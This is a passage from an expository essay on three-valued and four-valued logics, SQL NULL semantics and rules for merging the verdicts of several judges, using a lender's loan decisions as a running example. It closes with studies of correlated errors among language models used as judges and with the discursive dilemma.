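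Deciding whether a circuit has a hazard is NP-complete, even when at most one input can be unknown. Removing hazards is easier when few inputs can be unknown. For any fixed limit on the number of unknown inputs, Ikenmeyer and colleagues give a conversion that removes the hazards and enlarges the circuit only polynomially.

These lower bounds apply to circuits made of Kleene's gates, which cannot detect a U, whereas ordinary software can. For the staffing problem, a program can do the work of an enormous hazard-free circuit by running the usual fast algorithm twice, first with every unknown replaced by "unsuitable" and then with every unknown replaced by "suitable". If the two answers agree, every completion gives that answer, because all the others lie between these two extremes.

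In *Sensitivity and Query Complexity under Uncertainty*, Benson, Komarath and colleagues (2025) let the program detect a U, and they count the inputs it has to look up. Their hardest case is a large multiplexer, in which n control bits pick one of 2ⁿ data bits. Without unknowns, n + 1 look-ups are enough: the control bits and the data bit they point to. With unknowns, the program may have to look up all 2ⁿ + n inputs. For n = 10, the worst case rises from 11 look-ups to 1,034. If all the control bits are unknown, the output is settled only when all 1,024 data bits agree. Letting the program choose its look-ups at random doesn't change the order of growth. For monotone functions, the two-run method shows that unknowns at most double the number of look-ups.

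### Six values cut down to three

Perhaps three values are too few to describe partial knowledge. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin (2019), in *Do We Need Many-valued Logics for Incomplete Information?*, start from a set of possible worlds and ask what somebody might know about a proposition's truth across them. They arrive at six consistent possibilities. A program that is part of the way through checking completions gives an idea of the differences:

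| What the program knows | Value |
|---|---|
| The proposition is true in every world | t |
| It is false in every world | f |
| It is true in some world and false in another | s |
| It is true in some world; perhaps in all | st |
| It is false in some world; perhaps in all | sf |
| Nothing yet | u |

K3 does not distinguish between the last four. Separating them looks like an improvement, because a program can stop searching once it has found both a favourable and an unfavourable completion, but not if it has found neither.

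Console and colleagues then require the logic to suit a database. Database software speeds up queries by rewriting them, which relies on two laws of two-valued logic. Idempotence means that "p AND p" and "p OR p" both equal p. Distributivity means that "p AND (q OR r)" equals "(p AND q) OR (p AND r)", and that the same holds with AND and OR swapped. K3 is the largest part of the six-valued logic that contains t and obeys both laws.

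Requiring idempotence is enough to remove the three extra values. If p and q are each true in some world, those may be different worlds, so nothing follows about "p AND q", and the table gives u for st AND st. Two propositions with the value s have a conjunction that is false in some world and may never be true, so s AND s is sf. By the same reasoning as for st AND st, sf OR sf is u. Only t, f and u keep their value when combined with themselves under both AND and OR. This justifies K3 as an engineering choice, but it doesn't answer Dubois's objection, which applies to six values as well as three. When p has the value s, "p AND p" also has the value s, but the table gives sf because the same entry must also cover two unrelated propositions.

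Database queries also use "every" and "some", as in "some applicant has no fraud flag". Console and colleagues prove that, over databases with missing entries, logic with these quantifiers gains no expressive power from K3, the six values or nearly any other many-valued logic. For each truth value, they write an ordinary two-valued formula that is true exactly when the original formula has that value. For example, "Income is above 20,000" has the value U exactly when the income field is empty, and a two-valued formula can test for that. "A AND B" is T exactly when A is T and B is T, so they can build the translation of a larger formula from the translations of its parts.

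The authors conclude that SQL's designers chose the right propositional logic but overlooked that they could have done without it. The authors don't recommend removing it, because forty years of work on fast query evaluation assumed a three-valued logic and the translated queries might run slowly. The theorem covers what a query language can express but leaves open which language leads to fewer mistakes. In two-valued logic, the query writer has to add every test for an empty field by hand.

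### NULL in SQL

*No More Nulls!* (2023) explains that SQL marks an empty field with NULL and gives any comparison with NULL the value U. SQL is the most widespread use of K3, so it is a good test of whether the objection matters in practice.

Ciucci gives a query for which SQL misses a correct answer. A supplier is in London, and the city of a part is NULL. The query selects supplier-part pairs in which the two cities differ or the part's city is not Paris. Both comparisons are unknown (U), so the OR is U, and SQL leaves the pair out. But the pair qualifies whatever the part's city is. If the part is in Paris, its city differs from London, and if it is anywhere else, its city is not Paris. Kleene's OR uses only the truth values of the two comparisons, so it doesn't account for their dependence on the same missing value.

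Other surprises come from SQL's departures from K3. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) compares three queries that most programmers would expect to be equivalent. Suppose the lender has two applicants, one numbered 1 and one whose number is missing, and a fraud list with a single entry whose number is also missing. The lender wants to find the applicants who are not on the fraud list.

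- With NOT IN, SQL returns nobody. Comparing 1 with NULL gives U, and NOT U is U, so the search leaves applicant 1 out.
- With NOT EXISTS, SQL returns both applicants. The inner search for a matching fraud entry finds no row for which the condition is T, so SQL treats the match as definitely absent.
- With EXCEPT, SQL returns applicant 1. This operation treats NULL as equal to NULL, so it removes the applicant whose number is missing.

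If the blank fraud entry turns out to belong to applicant 1, both NOT EXISTS and EXCEPT have cleared somebody who was on the list. K3's tables cannot produce that kind of error. It arises with NOT EXISTS because SQL turns a U into an F inside the query and then negates it, which gives T. Turning U into F breaks information-monotonicity, so a settled answer is no longer guaranteed to stay settled when missing values are filled in.

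Database researchers measure such failures against the certain answers, the rows a query would return under every completion. The London query misses a certain answer, and the fraud query with NOT EXISTS returns rows that are not certain. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites earlier work that found SQL makes both kinds of error. According to Console, Guagliardo and Libkin in *Approximations and Refinements of Certain Answers via Many-Valued Logics*, vendors accept this because certain answers take a lot of computation, while Kleene's tables are fast to evaluate.

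NULL also has too many meanings for any one logic. Toussaint and others (2022) surveyed database practitioners and identified 23 uses of it. According to Aref and colleagues, the most common include a value that exists but is currently unknown, an attribute that doesn't apply, a complete lack of information, dirty data, and a known value deliberately left unrecorded, such as a confidential one. Only the first of these fits K3's U well. If the blank is the income of an unmarried applicant's spouse, for example, there is no completion to consider. *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion because SQL queries don't behave as they would if NULL meant "unknown".

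Aref and colleagues, who worked on a rival language called Rel, would drop both the third truth value and NULL. They report that two-valued evaluation gives the same results as SQL's on all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks, and that respondents in a user study preferred it by about two to one. The benchmark results show that the third value seldom matters for typical queries, but that isn't a reason to keep or remove it. The preference is understandable because, under two-valued evaluation, the rows that meet a condition and the rows that fail it add up to the whole table, as most people expect.

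They add up because the blank rows now count as failures. A comparison between NULL and a number is false, so "income above 20,000" is false for an applicant whose income is missing, and "NOT (income above 20,000)" is true. A search for applicants who don't earn more than 20,000 would return that applicant, which repeats the lender's default guess. Rel avoids this by not storing blanks. Incomes can go in their own table, with rows only for applicants whose income is recorded, and the lender then has to write a separate rule for applicants without a row.

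## Consensus, acceptance and majority as logical operators

A lender can also have several answers to one question. Suppose it sends an applicant's payslip to two document examiners and asks each whether it is genuine. One says yes and the other can't tell yet. The loan rule takes only one value for "the payslip is genuine", so the lender has to merge the two verdicts. Each examiner is a judge, which here means any source of a verdict: a person, a sensor, a model or one run of a model.

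AND and OR also turn two values into one, but they join different propositions, such as "the payslip is genuine" and "the income is high enough". The examiners' verdicts are about a single proposition. If one examiner says T and the other says F, AND returns F and OR returns T, regardless of which examiner is more skilled.

The bias also depends on how the lender words the question. If it asks whether the payslip is genuine, AND combines the verdicts T and F into F, so the lender concludes that the payslip is not genuine. If it asks whether the payslip is forged, the examiners' verdicts become F and T. AND again returns F, so the lender concludes that the payslip is not forged. A lender can still use AND to give every examiner a veto, but it is then evaluating a different proposition, "both examiners passed the payslip".

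### Four operators for one question

These four operators treat T and F alike:

- The consensus operator returns the common value when all judges agree, and U otherwise.
- The accept-anything operator returns whatever value any judge has settled on, and U if none has or if they conflict.
- Signed majority counts T as +1, U as 0 and F as −1, and returns the sign of the sum. It therefore ignores judges who answer U.
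- Kleene majority returns T or F only if that side wins however the undecided judges later vote.

In *Kleene's Three Valued Logics and Their Children*, Fitting writes consensus as ⊗ and acceptance as ⊕, and describes consensus as the most information that two sources agree on. Fitting also calls acceptance "gullibility", since a gullible person believes whatever anyone says.

The order of the judges makes no difference, so six rows cover every case with two judges.

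| Votes | Consensus | Accept-anything | Signed majority | Kleene majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, T | T | T | T | T |
| T, U | U | T | T | U |
| T, F | U | U | U | U |
| U, U | U | U | U | U |
| U, F | U | F | F | U |
| F, F | F | F | F | F |

With two judges, signed majority is the same operator as accept-anything. Kleene majority is the same as consensus, because a majority of two judges is both of them. A third judge separates all four:

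| Votes | Consensus | Accept-anything | Signed majority | Kleene majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, U | U | T | T | T |
| T, T, F | U | U | T | T |
| T, U, U | U | T | T | U |
| T, U, F | U | U | U | U |

Swapping T and F in the votes swaps them in the results. When all three judges give the same answer, every operator returns that answer.

Fitting's ranges of possible values, such as [0, 1] for U, show how consensus and acceptance are related. Consensus takes the smallest range that covers both judges' ranges, so it keeps every value that either judge considers possible. Acceptance takes the overlap, which contains only the values that both consider possible. The same method works for probabilities. If one judge puts the chance that the payslip is genuine between 0.6 and 0.8 and the other puts it between 0.7 and 0.9, consensus gives 0.6 to 0.9 and acceptance gives 0.7 to 0.8. Fitting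 leaves acceptance undefined when the ranges do not overlap, as with T and F. The accept-anything operator returns U in these cases.

That choice can make the result depend on the order of the votes when a program merges verdicts as they arrive. If it merges T with F, it gets U, and merging this with another T gives T. If the two T's arrive first, it gets T, and merging this with F gives U. To avoid this, the program has to keep all the votes and apply the three-judge definition to them at once. With consensus, it can safely merge verdicts in pairs.

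For three judges a, b and c, Kleene majority is the formula

(a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (a AND c)

The majority formula does not negate any vote, so K3 gives the exact answer for every combination of unknowns. The formula reduces to a AND b if the third vote, c, is always F, to a OR b if c is always T, and to the consensus of a and b if c is always U. Merging two verdicts with AND therefore has the same effect as adding a third examiner who rejects every payslip and taking the majority.

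The formula grows quickly with the number of judges. Nine judges need 126 clauses of five votes each. It is easier to count the votes and return T if more than half of all the judges voted T, F if more than half voted F, and U otherwise. The program has to count the T and F votes separately, because the sum of the votes is not enough. T, T, F and T, U, U both add up to 1, but Kleene majority returns T for the first and U for the second. Signed majority and consensus need only the sum. With n judges, signed majority returns T if the sum is at least 1, while consensus requires a sum of n. Both are threshold logic, in which a gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with two cut-offs. *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1965 count in which 471 of the 19,683 two-input operators work this way.

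### What a late vote can change

Suppose the lender asks three examiners and uses signed majority. One says the payslip is genuine and two are undecided, so the votes are T, U, U and the result is T. The lender approves the loan. The other two examiners then both decide on F, which makes the votes T, F, F and changes the result to F. Signed majority is therefore not information-monotone. Adding examiners doesn't fix this, since one T and a hundred U's still give T.

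Kleene majority returns U for T, U, U, because each of the three clauses is U. It is built from AND and OR, so the theorem about K3 formulas applies and no later vote can overturn a result of T or F. Counting votes gives the same conclusion for any number of judges, since once more than half have voted T, the rest are too few to outvote them.

Consensus also passes the test, because it returns T or F only when no vote is unknown. It is also monotone in the truth order, since moving one vote from F towards T never makes the result less true. For two judges, it is one of the 20 operators that Damera and colleagues count as monotone in both orders. The other three operators are monotone in the truth order too, so of the two orders, only the information order distinguishes the four.

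Accept-anything fails the test, but less badly than signed majority. Given votes of T and U, it returns T, but if the undecided judge settles on F, the result becomes U. A late vote can make the lender withdraw a verdict but never reverse it, because the vote that produced the T remains.

Whether the failure of signed majority matters depends on what the examiners mean by U. An examiner may answer U because she has not looked at the payslip yet, or because she has finished and cannot tell. If every U is final, no later vote can flip the result, and ignoring the undecided examiners is reasonable. Kleene majority then has the opposite fault, because it returns U forever if two of five examiners say T and the other three will never have an opinion.

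The lender can use both Kleene majority and signed majority by setting a deadline. It applies Kleene majority while votes are still coming in, then closes the vote at the deadline and applies signed majority to the votes it has. The two stages cannot conflict, because if more than half of all the examiners have voted T before the deadline, the T's will still outnumber the F's when the vote closes.

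Acceptance is also safe when the judges cannot contradict each other, as with Kleene's AND. If p is U and q is F, a program that evaluates "p AND q" by McCarthy's left-to-right rule returns U, while one that works from right to left returns F. The two programs are judges of the same proposition. One may return F where the other returns U, but they can't return T and F for the same inputs. Fitting shows that accepting a T or F from either program gives the AND of strong Kleene logic, and that taking their consensus gives the AND of weak Kleene logic. Acceptance isn't information-monotone in general, but it is here because it never has to combine T with F.

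### Silence and conflict

Consensus returns U both when neither examiner has replied and when one says T and the other says F. In the first case the lender can wait, but in the second both examiners have already voted, so the lender needs another examiner or a call to the employer. The other three operators also return U in both cases, so the lender can't use them to tell which problem it has.

Belnap's four-valued logic distinguishes missing information from conflicting information. *How a Computer Should Think* (Belnap, 1977, republished in 2019) proposes it for a computer that answers questions from a database with several sources. The sources may contradict each other, and an error about one applicant's payslip should not affect answers about other applicants. In two-valued logic it could, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Belnap's computer therefore records whether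 any source has asserted each proposition and whether any source has denied it.

| Some source has asserted it | Some source has denied it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | U (Belnap's "neither") |
| Yes | No | T |
| No | Yes | F |
| Yes | Yes | B ("both") |

In the information order, B is above both T and F. The computer accepts two reports by keeping every assertion and denial in either, so accepting T and F gives B instead of U.

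This makes acceptance information-monotone. With votes T and U, the result is T. If the undecided judge then votes F, the result becomes B, which is above T in the information order. The three-valued operator had no value above both T and F, so it returned U and lost both votes. Adding B also means that the order of the votes no longer matters. T and F give B, and another T leaves the result at B. Two T's followed by an F also give B.

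But the guarantee is weaker than in K3, where a lender who acts on a T knows that no missing input can change it. In Belnap's logic, a T can still become B. Fitting therefore treats one report from a reliable person as a lower bound, so the proposition is "at least true", meaning T or B. A loan approved on one examiner's report can still turn out to depend on a disputed payslip, although the record will show the dispute.

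The fourth value does not help consensus. To take the consensus of two reports, the computer keeps an assertion or a denial only if it is in both, so T and F still give U. The lender can get the missing detail by computing both operators:

| Votes | Consensus | Acceptance with B |
|---|---|---|
| T, T | T | T |
| T, U | U | T |
| T, F | U | B |
| U, U | U | U |

Each row has a different pair of results, so the lender can distinguish agreement, a single vote, a conflict and silence. Acceptance alone would give the same result for one vote for T as for two.

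AND and OR also have four-valued versions, in which B AND U is, surprisingly, F. Belnap's computer marks "p AND q" as asserted if both parts have been asserted, and as denied if either part has been denied. Suppose the examiners disagree about the payslip and nobody has looked at the income. "The payslip is genuine AND the income is high enough" is then B AND U. The payslip part has been denied and the income part has not been asserted, so the value is F. This correctly records what the sources have reported, but it is a poor reason to refuse the loan, because both parts may well be true. K3 never returns an F that some completion contradicts, a guarantee that is lost once B is among the inputs. The example supports Dubois's view that ignorance and contradiction are not truth values.

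Belnap's scheme also assumes that each source only asserts or denies, but a source could be another such computer, which might report that its own sources conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* considers a central computer that collects such reports. If one computer reports "true only" (T) and another reports "both" (B), the central computer has to store the set {T, B}. Reducing this to B would lose the information that one computer found no evidence against the proposition. Each of the four possible reports may be present or absent, so the central computer needs 2⁴ = 16 values. These also let it distinguish an examiner who reports that she can't tell from one who has sent no report.

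### Bilattices

In 1988 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg generalized Belnap's four values to structures called bilattices. A bilattice is a set of truth values with a truth order and an information order. In each order, any two values have a greatest lower bound (the highest value below or equal to both) and a least upper bound (the lowest value above or equal to both). AND and OR are, respectively, these bounds in the truth order, and consensus and acceptance are the same bounds in the information order. K3 is not a bilattice, because no value lies above both T and F in the information order.

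Definitions of a bilattice differ in how closely they connect the two orders. Fitting uses the interlacing conditions, which require each of the four operators to be monotone in both orders, and Belnap's logic satisfies them. The result of acceptance therefore never loses information when a judge casts a vote, and never becomes less true when a judge moves from F towards T.

Fitting (2002), in *Bilattices Are Nice Things*, gives an example that suits the lender well. The truth value of a proposition is a pair of sets, containing the people who say it is true and the people who say it is false. If Ana and Ben think the payslip is genuine and Chloe thinks it is forged, the value is

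⟨{Ana, Ben}, {Chloe}⟩

A person who hasn't answered is in neither set, and a person who sees good reasons on both sides can be in both. The value rises in the information order when somebody joins either set, and in the truth order when somebody joins the first set or leaves the second. If two branches of the lender hold separate records, acceptance keeps every opinion that appears in either record, while consensus keeps only the opinions that appear in both.

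Even with only three people, the record has 4³ = 64 possible values, but keeping this larger record lets the lender choose an operator later. The lender can use the recorded names to compute a signed majority, a Kleene majority or a consensus of the three examiners. It couldn't recover the votes if it stored only the merged value.

Ginsberg's general construction measures the evidence for a proposition and the evidence against it on separate scales, which can differ. One expert might state the case for the payslip as a probability, while another either objects or stays silent. In a smaller example, Fitting allows two levels of evidence for a proposition (none and convincing) and three against (none, weak and convincing). This gives six truth values, including "true with doubts", which means that the evidence for is convincing and the evidence against is weak.

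### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May had already characterized one of the four operators in work on elections. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considers a group choosing between two alternatives. Each voter prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent, and the group's decision has the same three possibilities. These correspond to T, F and U. May imposes four conditions:

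1. The rule gives exactly one result for every list of votes.
2. The result does not depend on who cast which vote.
3. If every vote changes from T to F or from F to T, the result changes in the same way.
4. If the result is T or U, and one voter moves towards T while the others stay put, the new result is T.

Signed majority is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The lecture *May's Theorem* proves this in two steps. By condition 2, only the numbers of T's and F's matter. Suppose these numbers are equal. Exchanging T and F in every vote leaves both numbers the same, so the result must stay the same, but by condition 3 it must also be reversed. Only U is its own reverse, so a tie gives U. Next, suppose there are more T's than F's. Changing the surplus T's to U's would create a tie, which gives U. Changing them back one at a time moves one voter towards T at each step, so by condition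 4 the result becomes T at the first step and stays T. By condition 3, the result is therefore F when there are more F's than T's.

AND fails condition 3, so its answer depended on whether the lender asked if the payslip was genuine or asked if it was forged. Consensus meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, which May called positive responsiveness. With votes T and F, consensus returns U. If the judge who voted F becomes undecided, condition 4 requires T, but consensus still returns U. Kleene majority also fails condition 4, since it returns U for both T, F, U and T, U, U.

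In exchange, both operators are information-monotone, which no rule for two or more judges can be while meeting all four of May's conditions. Only signed majority meets all four, and it returns T when one judge votes T and the others are undecided. If one of the others then settles on F, the vote is tied and the T must be withdrawn. A lender who wants final verdicts therefore can't let every single vote break a tie.

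Replacing condition 4 with information-monotonicity leaves few possible operators for two judges. By conditions 2 and 3, the votes T and F must give U. The votes T and U must also give U, because if they gave T, the result would have to stay T when the undecided judge switched to F. For the same reason, F and U must give U, and so must U and U. If we also require that two T's give T, consensus is the only operator left.

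With more judges, other rules are possible, but none gives a verdict in more cases than Kleene majority. If neither side has more than half of all the judges, the undecided judges could vote so that the two sides tie, with one judge still undecided if the total is odd. Conditions 2 and 3 require U for a tie, so an information-monotone rule must return U before those votes are cast. Such a rule can therefore return T or F only when one side has more than half of all the judges, and Kleene majority gives a verdict in every such case.

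The lender can also choose a stricter threshold. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes a family of rules that treat two alternatives as tied unless a fixed proportion of the voters, above one half, prefers one of them. The strictest is the consensus operator, called the "Pareto-extension rule" in the paper. With five judges, a threshold of three votes gives Kleene majority, five gives consensus, and four gives a rule between them. All of these rules are information-monotone if the threshold is a share of all the judges, not just those who have voted.

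The conditions of May's theorem require equal treatment of the voters and of the alternatives, which is desirable in an election, but the theorem does not show that the majority is likely to be right. A lender with one experienced examiner and two trainees may have good reason to drop condition 2, which requires treating the three equally.

### Merging the inputs or the conclusions

When judges assess several inputs to a rule, the lender can merge their verdicts on each input and then apply the rule, or let each judge apply the rule and merge the conclusions. With majority voting, the order can change the decision. Suppose the rule is "genuine payslip AND sufficient income", and the three examiners judge both parts:

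| Judge | Payslip genuine | Income sufficient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | T | T | T |
| Ben | T | F | F |
| Chloe | F | T | F |
| Majority | T | T | F |

Merging the inputs gives T AND T, so the lender approves the loan. Merging the conclusions gives F, so the lender refuses it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can face the same choice when voting on a case. Every examiner has voted on everything, so signed majority and Kleene majority agree, and information-monotonicity does not resolve the conflict.

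Consensus cannot produce such a contradiction. The consensus on an input is either U or the value that every judge gave it, so it never contains more information than any one judge's verdict. Because K3 formulas are information-monotone, if the rule gives T or F on the merged inputs, it gives the same value on each judge's own inputs, and the consensus of their conclusions is also that value.

Merging the inputs can still lose an answer. If only Ben and Chloe review the application, both conclude that it fails the rule, so the consensus of their conclusions is F. But their consensus on each input is U, and U AND U is U. Merging conclusions gives the lender a verdict more often, but the lender can't tell the applicant which requirement the application failed, because Ben and Chloe disagree about both.

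## What agreement among judges is worth

A verdict can be wrong even if no late vote could overturn it. When the examiners agree, how far the lender can trust them depends on how accurate each one is and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose three examiners check every payslip. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the payslip is genuine or forged. None of them ever answers U, and one examiner's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

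| Examiners who are right | Calculation | Share of cases | Majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.8³ | 51.2% | right | right |
| Two | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 38.4% | right | U |
| One | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² | 9.6% | wrong | U |
| None | 0.2³ | 0.8% | wrong | wrong |

The majority is right in 89.6 per cent of cases. Consensus is right in only 51.2 per cent, wrong in 0.8 per cent, and returns U in the other 48 per cent. It therefore gives a verdict in 52 per cent of cases (its coverage), and 98.5 per cent of those verdicts are right.

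Consensus achieves this accuracy by returning U whenever the examiners split, which happens on 48 of every hundred payslips. Majority voting would get 38.4 of those right and 9.6 wrong. That 80 per cent success rate is no better than one examiner working alone, because two equally good examiners who disagree cancel each other out, leaving only the third's judgement. If the lender phones the employer whenever the result is U, and a call always settles the matter, it makes five calls for each error it avoids. Consensus is therefore the better rule if an error costs more than five calls.

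A larger panel widens the gap between the two rules. With nine such examiners, consensus is almost never wrong, but it gives a verdict in only 13 per cent of cases. The majority is right in 98 per cent of cases. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys the many proven results of this kind.

### When the judges share mistakes

Now suppose that in 30 per cent of cases two of the examiners copy the third. In those cases all three agree, and they are wrong 20 per cent of the time.

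| | Independent | Copying in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Consensus right | 51.2% | 59.8% |
| Consensus wrong | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Consensus unknown | 48.0% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy of consensus verdicts | 98.5% | 90.1% |

The majority loses only three points, but consensus makes eight times as many errors. The lender would have trouble noticing this because it doesn't know the right answers. It sees only that its examiners now agree on 66 per cent of payslips instead of 52, which looks like an improvement.

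Adding more examiners makes their unanimous verdicts less accurate. Nine examiners working independently rarely all agree, so most of their unanimous verdicts come from the cases in which they copied. Their unanimous verdicts are about 85 per cent accurate, and this figure falls towards the 80 per cent of a single examiner as the panel grows.

Judges can also err together without copying, because some questions are harder than others. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models a panel in which each question's difficulty sets the chance that any judge gets it right. The usual measure of shared error is the correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. In the copying example it is 0.3. With the same correlation and the same 80 per cent accuracy, the consensus verdicts of three judges in Liu's model are 92 per cent accurate on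 yes-or-no questions, close to the figure for copying. But with nine judges the accuracy rises to 98 per cent, because few questions are so hard that all nine miss them. To tell whether a bigger panel would help, the lender therefore needs to know why its judges fail together as well as the correlation between their mistakes.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so we can expect them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the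 average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks. Some of this agreement is due to tempting wrong options, which would attract independent judges too. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models that came from the same company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

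These measurements matter less for judges who answer only T or F, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Two judges who are both wrong always agree, so what counts is how often they are wrong on the same question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for this. If the judges' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

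P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two examiners are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the first term is 0.04. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.048, which more than doubles the rate of shared errors.

The formula also helps explain why choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett's team tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. The first term of the formula doesn't depend on the correlation, so a more independent judge may not reduce shared errors if it is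 also less accurate.

The same researchers then used the models' own yes-or-no answers. For the typical pair of models, 8 to 37 per cent of what both accepted was false on three of the datasets, and under 3 per cent was false on a fourth, made of simple factual statements. The models had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so the rates would probably be lower for models that can reason before they answer.

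A lender can find some shared errors without knowing any right answers. It asks each examiner about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "the payslip is genuine" and "the payslip is forged". If both examiners accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. On the three harder datasets, this test alone proved that at least 2 to 11 per cent of the jointly accepted claims were false. The test can't detect examiners who accept the false claim and reject the true one, since their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

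Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts the loss in terms of votes. Nine models from seven families had to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

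With this correlation, adding judges cannot raise the total above about 2.6. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9 per cent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on 99.99 per cent. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items that had divided them, so some of the 29 unanimous "errors" may be defensible readings. This is a further reason not to treat unanimity as proof when the answers are contested.

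Repeated runs of one model are even less independent as judges than different models are. Liu found that errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question and found that agreement among them only weakly predicted correctness. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, whose answers agreed more often without being more accurate.

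Shared errors need not affect T and F equally. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched company filings for a particular kind of loan condition. Other language models then read a sample of the filings in full. They confirmed the condition in 138 of the 140 filings that all four systems had marked yes, and found it in 16 of the 220 that all four had marked no. Across the whole collection, the four systems together missed an estimated one in eight of the filings that contained the condition. None of the 16 misses was a clause that the systems had simply overlooked in their extracts, so a fifth system working from the same extracts might well have missed them too, however different it was from the other four.

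### Ensembles that answer only when they agree

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the drawbacks of requiring strict agreement. Using the answers of 38 models to ten benchmarks, they scored panels of five. A panel answered a question only if enough of its members gave the same answer, with the minimum set at three, four or five, and otherwise abstained. The table gives averages per 100 questions for panels not picked for diversity.

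| Members who must agree | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 84.3 | 71.6 | 12.7 | 85% |
| Four of five | 57.5 | 51.8 | 5.7 | 90% |
| Five of five | 30.0 | 28.2 | 1.9 | 94% |

Accuracy here is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions answered. Requiring unanimity cut the wrong answers from 12.7 to 1.9 but left 70 questions in 100 unanswered. Raising the requirement from three votes to four lost about three right answers for each wrong one avoided, and raising it from four to five lost about six.

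The models were more accurate when they were unanimous, so their errors did not always coincide. But their unanimous verdicts were right only 94 per cent of the time, whereas five independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time would be right in 99.9 per cent of their unanimous verdicts.

Tieman and Markou also tried to pick panels whose members fail differently. They used a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in how the models put together their replies to unrelated chat prompts, and chose the 200 most varied panels. Under the three-vote rule, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable panels. Under the four-vote rule, they answered fewer questions and were no more accurate when they did answer. Under unanimity, the differences were too small to be sure of. Diversity helps a majority because the other members can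 outvote an error, but under a stricter rule dissent also blocks right answers.

The reliability of a unanimous answer depends as much on the subject as on the agreement rule. Liu's panel of four models from different companies was unanimous on 85 per cent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 99.5 per cent of those answers were right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 76.9 per cent of its unanimous answers were right. Liu calls the rate at which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no rule based on agreement can detect these errors. The floor on GPQA was 3 per cent of all questions, but the reported rates imply that the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198, so six shared errors made up nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers. A lender should therefore divide shared errors by the number of unanimous answers,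 not by the number of cases.

The science result may not carry over to other set-ups. Liu's panel chose the right answer on 37 per cent of the GPQA questions, while ordinary three-vote panels in Tieman and Markou's experiment did so on 77 per cent of the same set. Something in Liu's set-up probably lowered the models' scores on multiple-choice questions.

Requiring unanimous agreement can also make a system more consistent without making it more accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compares ensembles of two, five and ten models that predict only when all their members agree. Larger ensembles abstained more and contradicted one another less, but their predictions became more accurate only in some cases.

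### Majorities that contradict themselves

When questions are linked, a majority can go wrong even if no examiner has made a mistake in reasoning. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the examiners in the doctrinal paradox, accepted by majority that the payslip was genuine and that the income was sufficient, but rejected "genuine AND sufficient". List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat this as more than a choice between two voting procedures, because when the group votes on all three propositions, its views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. They call this the discursive dilemma.

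In one example, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will vote for the purchase only if they think the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Employee | Serious danger | Effective device | Bearable loss | Give up the pay rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | F | T | F |
| 2 | F | T | T | F |
| 3 | T | T | F | F |
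| Majority | T | T | T | F |

Every premise wins by two votes to one, so the group's own premises commit it to a sacrifice that all three employees reject.

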